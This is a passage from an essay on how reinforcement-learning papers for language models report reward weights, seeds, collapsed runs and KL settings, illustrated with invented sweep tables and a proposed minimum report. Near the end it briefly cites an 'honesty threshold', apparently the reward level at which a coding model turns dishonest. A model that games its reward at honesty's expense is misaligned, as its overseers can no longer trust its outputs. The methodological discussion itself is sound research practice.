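Researchers complained about reporting in reinforcement learning before language models became its main use. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) found that results on simulated control tasks could depend heavily on the random seed and the scale of the reward. It called reporting all hyperparameters (the settings a developer chooses before training) the most important step towards reproducibility. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) describes splitting ten runs of one algorithm, all with identical settings, into two groups of five whose averages could look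 like the results of different algorithms. Every deep reinforcement learning paper that the 2017 study reviewed used five seeds or fewer, as did the study itself. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) returned to the problem of relying on so few runs.

Repeated training runs still seem uncommon. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) surveys methods for deciding which parts of a long output deserve credit for its reward, and audits 42 papers in full. Only one of the 15 papers on reasoning reported repeated training, compared with nine of the other 27, which mostly cover agents that act over many steps. The 42 papers are not a random sample, so these figures don't give a rate for the whole field.

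Researchers often cite the cost of training as their reason for not repeating runs. *Learn from the Gap* (2026) does so, and offers consistent results across several algorithms and model architectures instead. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (2025) makes a similar argument for its 16 configurations, each run with one seed. Consistency across configurations is good evidence for a large effect that has the same direction in all of them, and the second paper reports drops of more than 68 percentage points. It would be much weaker evidence for a bend in a response curve, which could occur at a different weight in each configuration. The second paper's researchers also tuned each configuration until its reward improved steadily, which would tend to remove collapsed runs from the results.

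One seed is sometimes enough, but the argument for this does not cover weight sweeps. *What Broke & Why* gives the example of a method for generating text faster, measured by how many drafted tokens the main model accepts. This number varied little between prompts, and by only 1.6 percentage points between sampling temperatures, so a single run could bound the error at about two points. The same chapter excludes differences between training runs and claims about stability from this argument, and a weight sweep involves both.

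*Magistral*, a technical report from a large laboratory, gives every reward weight: 0.1 for the right format, another 0.9 for a correct answer, 0.1 for keeping to one language, and a penalty of up to 0.1 for answers near or over the length limit. It also describes experiments that failed. But it doesn't include a sweep of the reward weights, so readers can't tell what would happen if the language weight were 0.2 instead of 0.1.

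*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) gives the formulas for its KL estimator and its advantages, which subtract the group's average without dividing by the standard deviation. Its section on post-training mentions a length penalty and a reward for consistent language, but gives no weight for either. It also recommends a weak KL penalty, or none, for areas such as mathematics, but doesn't report the coefficients or scores behind this advice. Speciale, a variant trained with a reduced length penalty, wrote longer answers on all eight benchmarks compared, for example 23,000 tokens instead of 16,000 on the 2025 AIME problems. A developer would expect this, but Speciale also had different training data and an extra reward method for proofs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty.

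A later report from the same company, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), attributes essentially all of the model's gains to better data and training environments under a fixed optimisation procedure. Developers who believe this have little reason to use compute on weight sweeps, but results from a fixed procedure can't show how other objective weights would have affected the model.

AI developers have become less open in general. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, 2025) reports that their average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The index covers much more than training, including data, computing power and the effects of products, so it is only indirect evidence about whether developers disclose reward weights.

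### Habits that hide a reversal

In the invented citation sweep from the previous section, the share of answers citing a source rose from 40% to 68% and then fell to 59%. The next table shows other ways to report the same runs, again with invented numbers. Total reward is the share of correct answers plus the citation weight times the share of answers citing a source.

| Weight | Citing, all outputs | Citing, valid outputs only | Citing, best checkpoint | Total reward |
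|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% | 41% | 0.70 |
| 0.01 | 51% | 52% | 52% | 0.72 |
| 0.03 | 62% | 63% | 63% | 0.73 |
| 0.1 | 68% | 70% | 69% | 0.77 |
| 0.3 | 63% | 72% | 71% | 0.85 |
| 1 | 59% | 74% | 73% | 1.20 |

The fall appears only when the figures cover all outputs from the final checkpoint. A paper that published results only for the chosen weight, 0.1, would give one figure, 68%. A reader who wanted more citations might then raise the weight and get fewer.

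When the citation weight rises from 0.3 to 1, citations fall from 63% to 59% and correct answers from 66% to 61%, but total reward still rises from 0.85 to 1.20 because the citation term is multiplied by a larger weight.

An overall benchmark score avoids this inflation, but it can still hide what happened to the weighted term. *Toward Skill-Native LLMs* (2026) tests four splits of the weight between correct answers and a "skill-entropy" reward meant to shape the structure of the reasoning. The overall score was best with 0.7 on answers and 0.3 on skill entropy, but the sweep doesn't show whether skill entropy itself improved as its weight rose. The two weights also sum to one while the KL coefficient stays fixed, and this combination can produce a reversal even with perfect training.

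A two-point ablation compares training with and without a term. In the invented sweep, weights of 0 and 1 give 40% and 59%, so the citation reward appears to simply work. In a real example, *Trust Your Memory* (2026) trains a model to control smart-home devices and varies the weight on the prefix reward, one part of its reward.

| Weight on the prefix reward | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 60.9% |
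| 0.3 | 62.0% |
| 0.5 | 60.9% |
| 0.7 | 57.8% |

A developer who tested only one positive weight could conclude that the term helps, does nothing or does harm, depending on the weight. The percentages match a test set of 389 cases, so the gain at 0.3 is four cases and the fall from 0.3 to 0.7 is 16. With only one figure per weight, the whole rise and fall across the sweep could be noise. The figures also measure accuracy, not the prefix reward itself.

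A sweep of three or four weights can miss a real reversal or show a false one. Toxicologists have long argued about the same problem. A standard animal study compares a control group with about three doses. Regulators often look for the highest dose that does no visible harm and set the safe limit well below it, which assumes that smaller doses are less harmful. Some researchers who study hormone-disrupting chemicals object that a few high doses can miss an effect that occurs only at low ones. Sceptics reply that, with so few groups, one odd result can make a curve appear to turn when it doesn't. The European Food Safety Authority's opinion on non-monotonic responses is part of this debate.

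The fall at a weight of 1 doesn't appear in the best-checkpoint column because those runs reached 73% before dropping to 59%. Stopping early may be sensible if the developer uses separate prompts to decide when to stop. But the paper needs to report the final figure, because anyone who trains for the full number of steps will get that result.

When a large weight makes more outputs invalid, scores computed only on valid outputs hide a fall in the score across all outputs. In the example, a fifth of the outputs are invalid at a weight of 1, so a score of 59% across all outputs becomes 74% across the valid ones.

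Whole training runs can disappear from an average in the same way. Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, tested 625 combinations of four PPO settings on five simulated robots, with 200 runs of each. They dropped combinations in which more than 10% of runs diverged and, for the rest, averaged only the runs that didn't diverge. This is reasonable for studying how well an algorithm performs at its best settings. In a weight sweep, the same rule would make a weight at which one run in twelve diverges look as safe as one at which none do. It would also leave out the weights at which training often fails.

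### A minimum report

A paper that makes a claim about the effect of a weight should report at least the following.

- Every weight the developer tried, including runs that crashed or that the developer abandoned. Otherwise the part of the curve where training fails may be missing.
- The unweighted value of each term at every weight, over all outputs and with the same number of attempts per prompt. The falls that Rombach and colleagues found are visible because they list the three quality scores separately.
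- The number of training runs at each weight and the spread between them.
- The share of runs that collapsed and the share of outputs that were valid, with the definition of each. An average can hide both.
- How the algorithm normalises advantages, because dividing by a group's standard deviation can cancel a weight.
- The KL estimator and whether the code puts it in the reward or the loss.
- The rule for choosing the final weight and checkpoint, and the data used to apply it. Choosing by test score favours lucky runs.

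The spread between training runs is different from the spread between evaluations of one model. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) evaluated nine finished models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points. (On a test with 30 problems, one more correct answer adds 3.3 points.) They recommend averaging at least ten evaluations. Averaging evaluations doesn't replace repeated training, so papers should state what their error bars measure, as a conference checklist reproduced in *Learn from the Gap* requires.

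A paper would have to report the KL estimator and its placement as well as the coefficient, because both made a large difference in the experiments by Shah and colleagues. In *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, Tang and Munos (2025) found errors in how several open-source projects and papers implement the penalty.

The next table shows the completed report for the citation sweep. All the numbers are invented. The sweep now includes a fifth run, which used the largest weight and collapsed.

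| Weight | Runs | Collapsed | Citing a source | Standard deviation between runs | Correct | Valid | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 40% | 1.4 | 70% | 99% | 4.1 |
| 0.01 | 4 | 0 | 51% | 1.8 | 71% | 99% | 4.3 |
| 0.03 | 4 | 0 | 62% | 1.8 | 71% | 98% | 4.8 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 0 | 68% | 1.8 | 70% | 97% | 5.6 |
| 0.3 | 4 | 0 | 63% | 2.4 | 66% | 88% | 7.9 |
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 59% | 2.2 | 61% | 80% | 9.8 |

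The standard deviations are in percentage points and refer to citations. A full report would give one for every measure. The notes to the table might read:

- A run has collapsed if fewer than 20% of its outputs are valid at the last step. The averages leave out the collapsed run, in which 3% of outputs were valid and 2% cited a source.
- All figures come from final checkpoints and cover every output to the held-out prompts.
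- The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward and divides by its standard deviation.
- The code subtracts the K1 estimate from the reward, with a coefficient of 0.01.
- Before the sweep, the developer decided to choose the weight with the most citations among those with no collapsed runs and accuracy within two points of the runs at zero. This rule selects 0.1.

The table shows that citations, the target quantity, fell when their weight was raised above 0.1, so this is not an ordinary trade-off. The table also lets a reader check the optimisation. Under the objective with a citation weight of 1, the models trained at 0.1 score 0.70 + 0.68 − 0.056, or about 1.32, while the surviving models trained at 1 score only about 1.10. Training at 1 therefore failed to find a better model for its own objective, even though one was available.

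### Can developers afford this?

A developer who can afford only one or two large runs cannot do a sweep of 24. Adkins and colleagues completed 4.3 million runs in about 4.5 years of GPU time, but their runs averaged only about 33 seconds each. Nobody could complete that many runs with a large language model.

However, most of the minimum report needs no extra training. Only the additional weights and seeds require more runs. The code already computes each term before adding them up, and the developer knows the normalisation, the estimator and which runs failed. A paper with a single run can include all of this, as long as it makes no claim about how the result depends on the weight.

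Developers can do much of that work on a smaller model. If a small run costs 2% as much as a full one, all 24 runs cost about half as much as a single full run. *MoE Proxy Models for Low-Cost Failure Reproduction and Diagnosis* (2026) proposes a related approach, which is to compress the large model and use the smaller version to reproduce failures in reinforcement learning. It cites earlier work in which small models helped choose settings for much larger ones and reproduced their instabilities, but that evidence comes from pretraining, where the model learns from a fixed body of text. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own outputs, so a small model may never produce the behaviour that causes trouble in a large one.

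Several results in earlier sections suggest that the best weight changes with model size. In *OASES*, the larger model did best with a smaller weight on step rewards. When Ackermann and colleagues used a language model as the judge, unregularised training failed much more badly in the larger of their two models, so a sweep on only the smaller model could have understated the problem.

The effect of a weight also depends on the training data. In experiments for *Magistral*, a model with 3 billion parameters was trained with an entropy bonus, and its entropy fell when the data was mathematics. With the same coefficient and a mixture of mathematics and code, its entropy rose far too much. A small-model sweep should therefore use the same data mixture, rewards and normalisation as the full run.

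Adkins and colleagues propose a way to measure how badly settings transfer between tasks. They take the average score with settings tuned separately for each task and subtract the average score with the best settings shared by all tasks. Suppose a weight of 0.1 scores 0.9 on one task and 0.4 on another, while a weight of 1 scores 0.5 and 0.8. Separate tuning gives an average of 0.85, and either fixed weight gives 0.65, so the sensitivity is 0.20. In their experiments, all three ways of normalising advantages improved PPO's tuned performance but increased this sensitivity. *Magistral* reports no significant difference between normalising by group, by batch or not at all, but it did not measure sensitivity to other settings. The same calculation could compare model sizes instead of tasks, though it would not show whether a particular term rose or fell.

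A developer can test whether the small model's curve holds at full size by training at a third of the default weight, at the default, and at three times the default. This adds only two runs if the default run already exists. In the citation example, a default of 0.1 would give about 62%, 68% and 63%, which would justify repeating the runs with new seeds. A default of 0.03 would give about 51%, 62% and 68%, and the check would miss the fall at 0.3. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) warns about curves like this one, where the best value may lie outside the tested range. The paper should then claim only that citations rose between 0.01 and 0.1.

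Theory can sometimes help developers choose the weights for these few runs. Bottman and Oblomkov's honesty threshold depends on a success rate that the developer can measure before training. For their first coding model, the predicted critical reward was 0.41, so runs at 0.35 and 0.5 would be more informative than runs at 0.1 and 1. Hwang and Hwang could likewise calculate roughly the weight at which their bonus for rare answers would start to prevent collapse. Such formulas exist for only a few kinds of reward, and a change in normalisation can move the threshold. Even with a formula, a developer still needs the runs to find out what happens at the chosen weights.
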